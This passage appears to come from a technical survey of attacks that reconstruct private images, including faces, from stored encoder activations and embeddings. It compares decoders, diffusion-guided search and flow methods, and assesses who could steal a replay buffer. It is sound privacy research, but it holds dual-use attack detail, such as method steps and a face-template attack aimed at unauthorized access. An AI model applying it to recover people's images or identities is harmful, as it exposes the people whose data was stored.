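Instead of searching anew for every image, an attacker can train a second network to map activations back to images. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, did this for several hand-designed image descriptors and for AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Given images $x_i$ and their activations $z_i$, they trained a decoder $f$ to minimise

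$$\sum_i\lVert x_i-f(z_i)\rVert^2 .$$

Training the decoder requires no gradients from the encoder, so black-box access is enough. The black-box attack by He and colleagues uses the same loss. It submits images to the encoder, trains a decoder on the resulting pairs of images and activations, and then passes each stolen activation through the decoder once.

Squared error makes the decoder blur whatever the activations leave uncertain, because its best output is the same probability-weighted average that the ideal attacker gives in Xia and colleagues' bound. If $m(z)$ is that average for an activation $z$ and the decoder outputs an image $a$, its expected error is

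$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-a\rVert^2\mid z\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-m(z)\rVert^2\mid z\big]+\lVert a-m(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term disappears because deviations from an average cancel out. The decoder can reduce only the second term on the right, so training pushes its output towards the average.

For example, suppose an activation shows that an edge is present but not exactly where, so a certain pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If the decoder outputs mid-grey (0.5), its squared error is always 0.25. If it outputs black or white, its squared error is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. Grey therefore has the lower average error, although neither possible photograph has a grey pixel there. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this effect to study encoders, because the amount of blur shows how much the activations leave undetermined.

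A decoder's averaged image can still reveal information that the search misses. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from AlexNet's final class probabilities. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search gave sharper images from the upper layers but lost colour and position. The search can return any smooth image with matching activations, while a decoder has also learned which of those images are common.

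A decoder's reconstructions can depend on the images used to train it. He and colleagues found little difference between training on the victim's own training images and on other images from the same distribution. When they trained on random noise instead, the decoder still worked well at the first layer of their CIFAR-10 network, but its reconstructions from the fourth layer were unrecognisable. Close to the input, a decoder can largely learn to undo the encoder's arithmetic, but at deeper layers it also has to learn from its training images what photographs usually look like.

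### Searching with an image generator

A generative prior can take the place of the smoothness penalty. If the pretrained generator $G$ turns a code $c$ into an image, a white-box attacker can search for the code that minimises

$$\lVert e(G(c))-z\rVert^2,$$

usually with penalties that keep $c$ in the range the generator expects. Every candidate is then an image the generator can produce, which rules out the noise-like matches that a search over pixels can find.

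This also limits the attack, because the generator may have no code for the victim's photograph. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, therefore search in stages. They use StyleGAN2, a generator whose early blocks control the overall composition and whose later blocks add detail. After finding a good code, they adjust the features inside the generator block by block, which can produce images that no code would. They limit each change to keep the result realistic. For black-box access, they replace gradients with a method that tries many variations and moves towards the better ones, which requires querying the encoder throughout the search.

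*DRAG* uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At step $t$, a noisy image is a mixture of a clean image and noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The model predicts the noise, and the attack rearranges the equation to estimate the clean image:

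$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

If $\alpha_t=0.64$, a noisy pixel value of 0.7 with predicted noise of 0.5 gives a clean estimate of $(0.7-0.6\times0.5)/0.8=0.5$. The attack then steers the generator towards the stored activations:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Estimate the clean image and run it through the encoder. Using the noisy image instead would be unreliable, because the encoder was trained on clean ones.
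3. Measure the distance between the resulting activations and the stored ones, and find the change to the noisy image that would reduce it.
4. Remove some of the noise, and nudge the result in that direction.
5. Put a little noise back and repeat, 16 times at each of 250 noise levels.

The attack uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which carries out these steps on a compressed code of the image and converts that code to pixels for the encoder. Denoising keeps the image plausible while the nudges keep it consistent with the activations. Lei and colleagues found that the attack fails if the nudges are too weak, but that stronger nudges can make the image less realistic.

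DRAG++, a variant of DRAG, starts from the blurry output of a trained decoder. It adds a moderate amount of noise to that image, then runs the guided denoising on the result. The decoder supplies the layout, so the diffusion model mainly has to replace the blur with detail.

A suitable prior matters most when the activations contain little information about the input. With a diffusion model trained only on images of bedrooms, DRAG reconstructed varied photographs well from shallow layers of CLIP but did much worse at deep ones. At the last layer, it still outperformed the other search methods that Lei and colleagues tested there.

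### Refining a blurry estimate in one step

DRAG evaluates the encoder thousands of times for every image. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, which avoids this by learning the whole inversion in advance from image–activation pairs. FIA-Flow uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a code $u_1$ and can decode that code back into an image.

In the first stage, an alignment network turns the activations into an approximate code $u_0$. Its training loss is

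$$\lVert u_0-u_1\rVert^2+\lVert \mathrm{Dec}(u_0)-x\rVert_1 ,$$

where Dec is the autoencoder's decoder and the second term adds up absolute pixel errors. This stage puts objects in roughly the right places. However, decoding $u_0$ directly gives a blurred picture, because approximate codes differ from the codes of real images that the decoder saw in training.

The second stage corrects the code by flow matching, a method that trains a network to move points from one distribution to another. It draws a straight line from the approximate code to the true one, $u_t=(1-t)u_0+t\,u_1$, and trains a network $v$ to predict the direction of travel from any point on it:

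$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(u_t,t)-(u_1-u_0)\rVert^2 .$$

At attack time, FIA-Flow takes a single step, $\hat{u}=u_0+v(u_0,0)$, and decodes the result. The network starts from the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so it doesn't have to learn from scratch what images look like.

With the flow loss alone, a single step would still give a blurry image. By the same argument as for the decoder, the best prediction at the start points to the average of the true codes that share the same $u_0$, so a single step ends at that average. But Ren and colleagues also train the final image to have a low LPIPS distance from the original, which penalises blur, and this term probably makes the one-step result sharp.

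### Predicting what remains uncertain

FIA-Flow returns one image for each activation, even if many images would fit. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, instead estimate the range of possible images and draw one from it. Their first network predicts the average code $\mu(z)$ with the usual squared error, $\mathbb{E}\lVert\mu(z)-u_1\rVert^2$. A second network predicts a covariance matrix $\Sigma(z)$, which describes how the true code tends to vary around that average. With $r=u_1-\mu(z)$ for the error of the first network, its loss is

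$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r+\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma\Big].$$

The first term penalises a predicted spread that is too small for the actual errors, and the second penalises one that is too large. For a single value with standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is $r^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln\sigma$. If every error has size 0.2, the loss is about −0.30 for $\sigma=0.1$, −1.11 for $\sigma=0.2$ and −0.79 for $\sigma=0.4$, so the network minimises the loss by predicting $\sigma=0.2$.

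The covariance matters because uncertain details usually span several positions. If the activations do not determine where an edge runs, the values along it have to shift together, because independent noise at each position would break up the edge. A full covariance matrix would be far too large to predict, so the network models only correlations within a five-by-five window of positions.

The attack then proceeds as follows:

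1. Predict the average and the covariance from the activations.
2. Draw a starting code $u_0=\mu(z)+A\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard random noise and $AA^\top=\Sigma(z)$.
3. Move the code towards that of a realistic image with a flow network, evaluated 20 times by default.
4. Decode the final code.

The flow network has almost the same loss as in FIA-Flow, but it also receives the activations and the predicted uncertainty $\sigma$ at each position:

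$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(u_t,t;z,\sigma)-(u_1-u_0)\rVert^2 .$$

Without the activations $z$ as an input, the flow would only have to produce realistic images, so it could turn the starting code for one photograph into a different photograph. With $z$ as an input and perfect training, each result would be a random sample from the distribution of images consistent with those activations. Many small steps move the code gradually toward one of these images, whereas a single step would produce their blurry average.

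Perera and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier. Starting from the average alone gave the highest PSNR but the worst results on the other four measures. Withholding the activations from the flow network worsened all five measures. Predicting a separate spread for each position was no better than using one fixed noise level everywhere, so the benefit came from the correlations between neighbouring values.

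The method assumes that activations have the same spatial layout as the image. This is true for a latent replay buffer that stores full activation maps, but not for one that stores pooled vectors.

### Data, cost and the kind of output

| Attack | Access | Training pairs | Cost per image | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search, He and colleagues | white-box | none | about 7 minutes | one match |
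| Trained decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox | black-box | about 1.2 million | about 5 milliseconds | one average |
| DRAG, Lei and colleagues | white-box | none | about 33 minutes | varies with the random noise |
| FIA-Flow, Ren and colleagues | black-box | 4,096 | one flow step | one fixed estimate |
| Predicted covariance, Perera and colleagues | black-box | 68,410 | 20 flow evaluations | a random sample |

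Lei and colleagues measured the times for the plain search and DRAG in the same tests on CLIP. The decoder's time comes from much older hardware and a different encoder, but the gap is too large for those differences to matter. At these speeds, inverting a buffer of 1,500 patterns, like the one Pellegrini and colleagues used, would take about 34 days with DRAG, a week with the plain search and less than 10 seconds with the decoder. An attacker who wants a whole buffer therefore has good reason to train a decoder first, while DRAG is fast enough for a few chosen records.

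Perera and colleagues needed 56 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train the model for their own method and 103 hours for FIA-Flow. If the encoder is frozen, the attacker has to train the model only once for the whole buffer.

The table shows how many pairs each team used, not the minimum needed. Ren and colleagues reduced theirs from 4,096 to 128 and could still recover the main object in some images from a deep layer. Pretrained generators make this possible because the attacker's pairs only have to teach the model how activations correspond to images. For a popular encoder, someone else may already have trained a model to do this. *TrustCLIP* (2026) tests its defence for CLIP features against a public combination of Stable Diffusion and an adapter trained on millions of image–feature pairs.

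### Plausible but false detail

A sharp reconstruction can look more trustworthy than it is. When a decoder cannot recover a detail, it usually produces a blur, so the viewer can see that the detail is missing. A generator instead produces a realistic detail that may not have been in the original. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) makes the general point that a trained inversion model's output depends on both the activations and what the model learned from its own data.

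Even simple decoders sometimes add details that are missing from their input. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to produce colour pictures from hand-designed descriptors of greyscale images, which contained no colour information. The decoder often coloured grass, trees, sea and sky correctly because it had learned their usual colours. It left some people grey and occasionally gave objects the wrong colour.

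Modern attacks can also produce reconstructions that look realistic without being accurate. Perera and colleagues compared their method with FeatInv, an earlier diffusion-based attack. FeatInv scored higher on a quality measure computed from the reconstruction alone, but its LPIPS distance from the original was roughly twice as large.

For text, an attacker can detect a wrong recovery by running the recovered text through the model and comparing its hidden states with the stored ones. This check is less useful for images because many images can produce nearly the same activations. A large mismatch still indicates a bad reconstruction, but a close match does not confirm the details. For example, a reconstructed face might match the stored activations well but resemble the wrong person.

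Methods that produce random samples offer a partial check on which details come from the activations. If a number plate shows different digits in each of five samples, the activations probably do not determine the digits. Agreement between samples is weaker evidence that the activations determine a detail. The generator may add the same detail every time because it is common, like green grass in a picture reconstructed from greyscale features.

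## How much of an image can be recovered, and from which layers?

Current attacks recover close copies of the original photographs from the early and middle layers of common image encoders. They usually recover the layout and often the main object from the last layers before pooling, but a generator supplies much of the detail. A single pooled vector reveals less of the image, although it can be enough to identify a person if the encoder learned to distinguish faces. Most of these results come from research on split inference, and all concern activations without added protection.

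### Depth in a convolutional network

Ren and colleagues tested FIA-Flow on ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, by attacking the third block in each of its four stages. In the fourth stage, this is the last block before pooling. They trained the attack on 4,096 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes, and tested it on 1,000 other photographs.

One test of what the reconstructions revealed was how often a ResNet-50 classifier gave them the original photograph's correct label. In another, a vision-language model, GPT-4o mini, described each original and its reconstruction and judged whether both showed the same main object.

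| Stage attacked | Numbers stored per image | PSNR | Correct label | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 802,816 | 30.0 dB | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 401,408 | 29.7 dB | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 200,704 | 26.3 dB | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 100,352 | 20.3 dB | 36.8% | 18.0% |

The storage figures assume the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

A ResNet-50 correctly labels about 76% to 80% of the original ImageNet photographs, depending on how it was trained. Reconstructions from the first three stages therefore keep nearly everything the classifier needs. The vision-language score is harder to interpret because it reaches only about 70% even for the near copies from the first stage. The model probably doesn't always pick the same main object when it describes two similar pictures. Both scores fall sharply between the third and fourth stages.

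Size does not explain the result at the fourth stage, although this is also the first stage whose activations contain fewer numbers than the image. For the same input, the last block of DINOv2-B, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, outputs 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 numbers, more than the image has, yet reconstructions from that block had a PSNR of only 20.1 dB, and the classifier labelled 42.8% of them correctly. Both results are close to those for the last block of ResNet-50, which outputs half as many numbers.

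How safe a deep layer appears also depends on the attack. At the last block of ResNet-50, the classifier recognised none of the reconstructions from Mahendran and Vedaldi's plain search. It recognised 27.3% of those from a search that used an untrained image network as its prior, and 27.7% of those from FIA-Flow trained on only 128 images.

### Depth in transformers

Lei and colleagues measured the same effect in vision transformers with DRAG, their white-box diffusion attack. The table shows the LPIPS distance between the reconstruction and the original, where a lower value means a closer match. Layer 0 is the step that turns image patches into vectors, before the first of twelve transformer layers. For the fourth column, they replaced DRAG's general image generator with one trained only on bedrooms.

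| Layer | CLIP, plain search | CLIP, DRAG | CLIP, DRAG with bedroom generator | DINOv2, DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.261 | 0.047 | 0.157 | 0.046 |
| 9 | 0.513 | 0.097 | 0.394 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.590 | 0.186 | 0.494 | 0.144 |

DRAG's reconstructions from halfway through CLIP were about as close to the originals as those from the first layers. Their distance from the originals then roughly doubled by layer 9, and again by layer 12. The plain search was already much worse by layer 6. Lei and colleagues used only 30 photographs, ten from each of three collections, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the effect of depth is far too large to be explained that way.

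An attacker hardly needs a generator to recover images from layers near the input. At layer 0 of CLIP, a trained decoder reached an LPIPS distance of 0.011, much better than DRAG. DRAG probably did worse because its images pass through Stable Diffusion's compressed code, which loses fine detail. At layer 12, DRAG did better, with a distance of 0.186 compared to 0.362 for the decoder. No attack was best at every depth, so a fair estimate of what a layer reveals is based on the best result from several attacks.

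### Architecture and training objective

Perera and colleagues attacked five recent encoders with the same method. ConvNeXt and Swin learned to classify images, DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP 2 and PE-Spatial learned to match images with text. They used 68,410 ImageNet photographs for training and 4,474 for testing, all at 512 by 512 pixels.

The reconstructions had a PSNR of 20.2 to 21.8 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 8% to 10% of the full range. But CLIP assigned 79.3% to 81.4% of them the same label as the originals. Although the encoders differ greatly in design, the attack recovered the main subject of most photographs from each of them.

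Reports conflict on whether some training objectives make an encoder easier to invert. *TrustCLIP* describes CLIP features as more reconstructible than those of convolutional encoders or self-supervised ones, which learn without labels. It attributes this to CLIP's training on matching web images with text, which it says keeps features close to the statistics of natural images. But Lei and colleagues obtained closer reconstructions from the last layer of the self-supervised DINOv2 than from the last layer of CLIP.

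Among the five encoders that Perera and colleagues tested, the two trained on images and text had the lowest LPIPS distance (PE-Spatial, 0.154) and the highest (SigLIP 2, 0.197). The training objective alone therefore does not predict how much of an image can be recovered from an encoder's features. CLIP features may still be easier to attack in practice, because public image generators already accept them as input.

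Qiu and colleagues tested a version of CLIP built on a convolutional network, and concluded that it reduced the success of their attack more than any other encoder. They suggest that its broader training task may be the reason. At the first of their three split points, the PSNR was lower for CLIP (16.0 dB) than for ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier (21.6 dB). However, the LPIPS distance was also lower for CLIP (0.150 compared with 0.240), so by that measure its reconstructions were closer to the originals. The comparison does not settle which encoder is safer, also because the two tests used different face collections and the attacker's generator matched the private images only in the CLIP test.

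### The attacker's own images

An attacker's generator or decoder may have been trained on images unlike the private ones, and this mismatch matters more at deeper layers. In the CLIP table, switching to the bedroom generator made little difference at layer 3 but raised the LPIPS distance from 0.186 to 0.494 at layer 12.

Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern with a much milder mismatch. They attacked ResNet-18, a small classifier, using 64-pixel faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Their generator was trained on photographs of other people in CelebA in one test, and on FFHQ, a separate collection with a wide range of ages and backgrounds, in another. Using FFHQ reduced the PSNR from 33.1 to 31.9 dB at the first split point, from 27.4 to 24.9 dB at the second, and from 21.8 to 18.9 dB at the third.

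Training on a sufficiently broad collection of images can make up for not knowing the private data. Ren and colleagues trained FIA-Flow on ImageNet and then tested it, without further training, on everyday scenes from COCO, a different collection. They measured how often an object detector found the same objects in the reconstruction as in the original. FIA-Flow scored 69%, while the best of the earlier attacks, which searched separately for each image, scored 50%. Lei and colleagues also successfully reconstructed aerial photographs with a general-purpose generator.

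These tests used ordinary photographs, faces and aerial views, but many of the privacy claims for latent replay concern medical scans. Perera and colleagues leave such specialised images to future work. A generator trained on everyday photographs might reconstruct chest scans poorly, though an attacker could train one on public scans instead. A mismatch between the training images and the private ones would probably matter little at an early layer.

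Hiding the encoder's weights appears to help much less than the results of Qiu and colleagues suggest. Their black-box attack on ResNet-18 reached only 19.3 dB at the first split point, while the white-box version reached 33.1 dB. But FIA-Flow reached 30 dB on ResNet-50 with only black-box access. The encoders and images differ, but the black-box attack on ResNet-18 more likely scored low because searching without gradients is inefficient. Training on pairs of images and activations avoids that problem.

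### Accurate pixels and recognisable pictures

A reconstruction that reveals the subject can have almost the same PSNR as one that does not. FIA-Flow first estimates an approximate code and then refines it. When Ren and colleagues decoded the unrefined code from the last ResNet-50 block, the PSNR was 20.36 dB and the classifier recognised 4.4% of the images. After refinement, the PSNR was 20.31 dB and the classifier recognised 36.8%. Perera and colleagues found a similar contrast on ConvNeXt. A simpler attack had a slightly higher PSNR than theirs (20.85 dB against 20.78 dB), but CLIP gave the reconstruction the same label as the original for only 24.1% of images, compared with 80.6% for their attack.

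Making a picture more realistic can even increase its pixel error. Suppose many images fit the stored activations $z$, and let $m$ be their average. If the attacker outputs $m$, the expected squared error is the spread of the images around it:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-m\rVert^2\mid z\big].$$

Now suppose the attacker outputs $\hat{x}$, one realistic image drawn at random from those that fit. The original $x$ and the draw $\hat{x}$ each deviate from $m$ by the same amount on average, and their deviations are independent, so

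$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2\mid z\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-m\rVert^2\mid z\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat{x}-m\rVert^2\mid z\big]=2V.$$

Doubling the squared error lowers the PSNR by $10\log_{10}2$, or about 3 dB. The sharp picture therefore scores lower than the blurred average, although a viewer could learn more from the sharp picture.

Ren and colleagues saw this trade-off when they refined FIA-Flow's codes in ten steps instead of one. At the last ResNet-50 block, the PSNR fell from 20.3 to 19.2 dB, while the share of reconstructions in which the vision-language model found the same main object rose from 18.0% to 38.3%. The classifier's score hardly changed, so an evaluation based only on PSNR or the classifier would not have shown the increase.

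### What other measures miss

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews the measures that researchers use for reconstruction attacks. It covers attacks that recover training images from a model rather than from stored activations, but several of its warnings apply to both. It defines an approximate reconstruction as one whose distance from the target, under a chosen measure, is at most some threshold $\varepsilon$. Under that definition, the claim that an attack can reconstruct an image has no precise meaning without a stated measure and threshold.

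A classifier's output can be misleading. Wen and colleagues showed that a classifier can assign images that look like random noise to a class with over 90% confidence. This may be a concern for the ResNet-50 results, because Ren and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 and also used one to judge the reconstructions. The judges in the tests by Perera and colleagues had no prior exposure to the encoders or their activations, which makes their scores more convincing.

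Wen and colleagues also warn that distances between activations depend on the network that computes them. Perera and colleagues ran their reconstructions back through each encoder and compared the resulting activations with the original ones. The average cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.052 for ConvNeXt and 0.591 for Swin. Yet the Swin reconstructions were slightly closer to the original images by LPIPS. Activation distance can therefore help rank reconstructions from one encoder, but it can't be used to tell which of two encoders reveals more.

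The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of two collections of images, and a lower score counts as better. It can be low even if every reconstructed face belongs to the wrong person, because it doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original. It can also be high when the reconstructions are useful. In tests by Wen and colleagues, one attack produced clearly visible faces and had an FID of 357.6, while another scored 234.7 although some of its images showed too little to be informative.

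Recognising an object is also much easier than recognising a person. ImageNet's classes include many breeds of dog, so a reconstruction can be labelled correctly as a golden retriever without revealing anything about the dog's owner. Qiu and colleagues reconstructed faces but measured only pixel error, SSIM and LPIPS, so their scores do not show whether anyone could recognise the people.

An average score can fail to show which people are at risk. An average LPIPS distance of 0.3 could mean that every reconstruction scores 0.3, or that half score 0.05, which makes them almost copies of the original photographs, and half score 0.55. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting coverage, the share of target images that an attack recovers, alongside average accuracy. For a replay buffer, coverage could be the share of records whose reconstructions fall below a stated distance or pass an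 identity test. The averages reported for split inference do not show this share.

### Face-recognition templates

The results so far are for activations that keep separate values for different parts of the image. Pooling averages those values into a single vector. In ResNet-50, it averages over 49 positions and reduces the last block's 100,352 numbers to 2,048, so the 36.8% recognition rate at that block does not apply to the pooled vector.

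Face recognition offers the clearest evidence on what a single vector can reveal. A recognition system stores a vector, called a template, for each enrolled person and compares it with the vector from a new photograph. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, reconstructed faces from these templates with black-box access to the encoder. They used 90% of the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ to train a small network that converts the target system's templates into the format that a public face generator accepts.

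They then generated five faces from each template, using 1,000 photographs of people absent from the training data. Four public face-recognition systems, each set to wrongly accept 1% of strangers, tested whether the generated faces matched the right person.

| Source of the template | MobileFace | ElasticFace | GhostFaceNet | ArcFace | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 encoder | 99.2% | 93.8% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
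| IR152 encoder | 95.0% | 85.2% | 58.4% | 70.3% | 77.2% |

When the team gave the templates to the generator without converting them, match rates averaged only 7.5% and 6.2%. The high rates therefore came from the information in the templates, not from a tendency of the recognition systems to accept any realistic face. Results still varied widely between systems, so testing against only one can greatly overstate or understate the attack's success. With lower-resolution photographs from another collection, the average match rate for IRSE50 fell from 83.7% to 63.3%.

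Storing only part of a template did not fully protect it. Given less than 30% of the numbers in each template, the attack still produced faces that ArcFace matched to the right person 32.5% of the time.

A match at this threshold would not identify someone in a large crowd, because comparing a generated face with 1,000 strangers would produce about ten false matches on average. But a match could support a suspicion about a particular person, and Han and colleagues designed the attack to gain unauthorized access through face-recognition systems. The result applies most directly to replay systems that use face-recognition encoders, because those encoders, unlike general image classifiers, are trained to preserve identity.

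### Identity without a faithful portrait

Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, used a simpler conversion and got more mixed results. They fitted a single linear transformation from face-recognition vectors to the vectors that general image generators accept. The fit took a few seconds and used 3,500 pairs of vectors from 350 people. They tested it on 1,500 photographs of 150 other people.

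The generated faces matched the originals on 76% to 83% of seven yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person had a beard or wore glasses. Leaving the vectors unconverted or transforming them randomly still gave 58% to 63% agreement, so much of the raw score comes from chance. The generated faces largely lost the person's identity, scoring between 0.04 and 0.16 against their originals, where photographs of the same person scored about 0.5 and photographs of different people about 0.08.

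This was a limitation of the generators, because the vectors still contained information about identity. CLIP associates many public figures with their names, so Rubab and colleagues converted the face vectors to CLIP's format and compared them with the vectors for 500 celebrity names. The correct name came first 63.0% of the time for the best face encoder and about 17% of the time for two convolutional face encoders, compared with 0.2% for guessing. An evaluator who looked only at the generated portraits would have concluded that all these vectors were nearly anonymous.

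This attack mainly threatens well-known people. In a test on another collection, it identified 11.6% of people with one photograph there and 95.2% of those with more than 50. It is also less reliable when the attacker's list may not include the right person. When half the people were missing from the list and the threshold allowed only 1% of them to be wrongly matched to someone on it, the attack correctly identified 25.9% of the people who were listed.

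### Pooled vectors from general image encoders

For comparison, Rubab and colleagues tested vectors taken directly from CLIP. These are closer to what some latent replay systems store, because CLIP was trained on general images and text, not specifically for face recognition. The generated faces matched the originals on 83% to 87% of the attributes, but their identity scores were only 0.10 to 0.17. However, the researchers could use the same kind of vector to pick the right celebrity from 500 names 88.7% of the time. A vector from a general-purpose encoder can therefore reveal a famous person's identity even if the face generated from it is inaccurate.

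An attacker may be able to learn what an image shows without reconstructing it. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) describes a method that recovers tags and written descriptions from single image vectors, including those from CLIP and from commercial models by Google and Cohere. The attacker aligns the stolen vectors with those of a model they control, then retrieves matching descriptions. The alignment only has to preserve which images are close in meaning, so the method can work even when a vector contains too little detail to reconstruct a recognisable picture.

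## Who could obtain a replay buffer, and what would they know?

Most of the attack results so far come from split inference, in which a server receives activations as part of the normal service. A replay buffer normally has no outside recipient, so an attacker has to steal or copy it, or find a system that shares it. But anyone who obtains one usually has more information than the server would, including the correct labels and often the encoder.

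### How a buffer differs from a stream of features

In split inference, each activation arrives once, and an outsider who breaks into the server later finds only what the server kept. A replay buffer exists to keep activations. In the design by Pellegrini and colleagues, batch $j$ replaces a random $1/j$ of the buffer. The chance that a record present after batch $m$ is still there after batch $n$ is therefore

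$$\prod_{j=m+1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{1}{j}\Big)=\frac{m}{n},$$

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Half of the records present after batch 10 are gone by batch 20, but it takes until batch 400 to lose half of those present after batch 200. The longer the system runs, the longer its records last.

The buffer in the main experiment kept only about 1% of the training frames, but it still covered nearly every object, because each batch was a short clip of a single object and the buffer kept a few frames from most clips. A small buffer protects people better when each example comes from a different person. A hospital that stored 1% of its scans, with one scan per patient, would leave out 99% of its patients.

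The buffer also stores the correct label with each activation, while a split-inference server normally has only the label its own layers predict. In a medical system, the correct label may be a confirmed diagnosis, which a thief could read without inverting the activation. The label could also help an inversion attack by narrowing the range of images the generator should produce.

A device that uses latent replay has to run every new example through the encoder, so it usually stores the encoder with the buffer. Anyone who copies both has white-box access to the encoder and can generate unlimited training pairs of inputs and latents. A split-inference server needs only the upper layers, but it can often download the encoder too.

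An attacker who lacks the device's own encoder could try the public model that encoder came from. This would work best against systems like those of Ostapenko and colleagues, which leave the pretrained model unchanged. Pellegrini and colleagues also trained their encoder on the first batch of new data, so the public version only approximates it.

Ageing may give some protection if the encoder is not completely frozen, because an attacker who searches for an image that matches old activations would be matching slightly outdated values. The protection is probably modest, since training the upper layers on aged activations reduced accuracy only slightly. The inversion tests described earlier used fresh activations, so they did not measure this effect.

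The main advantage of a local buffer is that it never crosses a network. In split inference, users send their activations to someone else every time they use the service. A local buffer leaks only if security fails or someone decides to share it, which makes a leak less likely but no less harmful.

### Possible holders

The table lists plausible cases, not documented incidents.

| Holder | What they would probably have | Suitable attack | New raw inputs too? |
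|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | buffer, labels and encoder | trained decoder, then a slower search on chosen records | no |
| Malware | buffer, labels and encoder | the same | often, through the camera or microphone |
| Holder of a cloud backup | copies from several dates, perhaps with the encoder | trained decoder | usually not |
| Insider | buffer, encoder and other records about the same people | matching known inputs against the buffer | often |
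| Federated server or client | shared encoder, model updates and any shared activations | gradient inversion or feature inversion | no |
| Buyer of used hardware | files left on the device | trained decoder or a slow search | no |

Malware that can read an app's private files may also be able to switch on the camera. If so, it would not need to invert activations to see what happens after the infection. The buffer would help it recover only images that the app processed before the infection and did not keep.

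A phone thief may learn far more from the owner's photographs than from a replay buffer. The buffer matters more on a home robot or smart camera that deletes its images after processing them. What a thief could recover also depends on the replay layer. The pooled vectors in the Android app by Pellegrini and colleagues would probably yield much less faithful copies of the images than full activation maps would.

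A cloud backup could break the promise that the data stay on the device, perhaps without the owner noticing. Backups also preserve records that the buffer has since dropped. By the formula above, 733 of the 1,500 records in a backup made after batch 200 would no longer be in the buffer after batch 391. Someone with both the backup and the later buffer would have 2,233 different records. If the backup includes the model, its encoder is the same age as the backed-up buffer, which reduces the mismatch from ageing.

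An insider who can open the original scans has no reason to reconstruct them. But a hospital may guard its patient archive more strictly than its model files. If it stores the buffer with the model files, staff who aren't allowed to see the scans may be able to reconstruct them from the stored activations. An insider who already has a scan from elsewhere could instead look for its match in the buffer.

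In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, note that privacy is often the main reason for choosing federated learning, but its distributed design also gives attackers a motive to breach that privacy. If each client keeps its own buffer and sends only model updates, the server never receives the buffer, but it may still be able to work out activations from the updates.

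Suppose the first layer above the replay layer computes $a=Wz+b$ from a stored activation $z$. With $\delta=\partial\ell/\partial a$ for the error at that layer, the gradients for a single record are

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial W}=\delta z^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b}=\delta .$$

Dividing any row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives the activation $z$, provided that entry is not zero. If the row is (0.1, 0.3) and the entry is 0.5, the activation is (0.2, 0.6). The server has the shared encoder, so it can then apply feature inversion. Real updates usually combine many records, which makes the individual activations harder to separate.

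If clients share activations directly, whoever receives them can skip this step. Some systems share class averages instead, which call for different attacks.

A buyer of used hardware cannot watch the previous owner through the camera, so the buffer may be the buyer's only source of images from the owner's home. The buyer also has plenty of time, so even DRAG is practical, though it would need about a month for the whole buffer. Whether the buyer finds anything depends on how the previous owner encrypted and erased the storage.

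### Are privacy attacks less worrying than they look?

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that much of the literature overstates the danger. Domingo-Ferrer objects to treating the release of a trained model as comparable to the release of its training data, because an attacker who has only the model must still extract something from it. Overestimating the risk can also lead to needless losses in accuracy, since differential privacy with meaningful settings can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more. The paper covers attacks on released models and on gradients, not on stored activations, so only some of its objections apply to a replay buffer.

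Its case against membership inference uses the example of Alice, who wants to know whether a model's training data included her neighbour Neil. Suppose she learns that the data contain a record with Neil's age, job and postcode. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record may belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny it is his. If several such records show different incomes, Alice cannot tell which income is Neil's.

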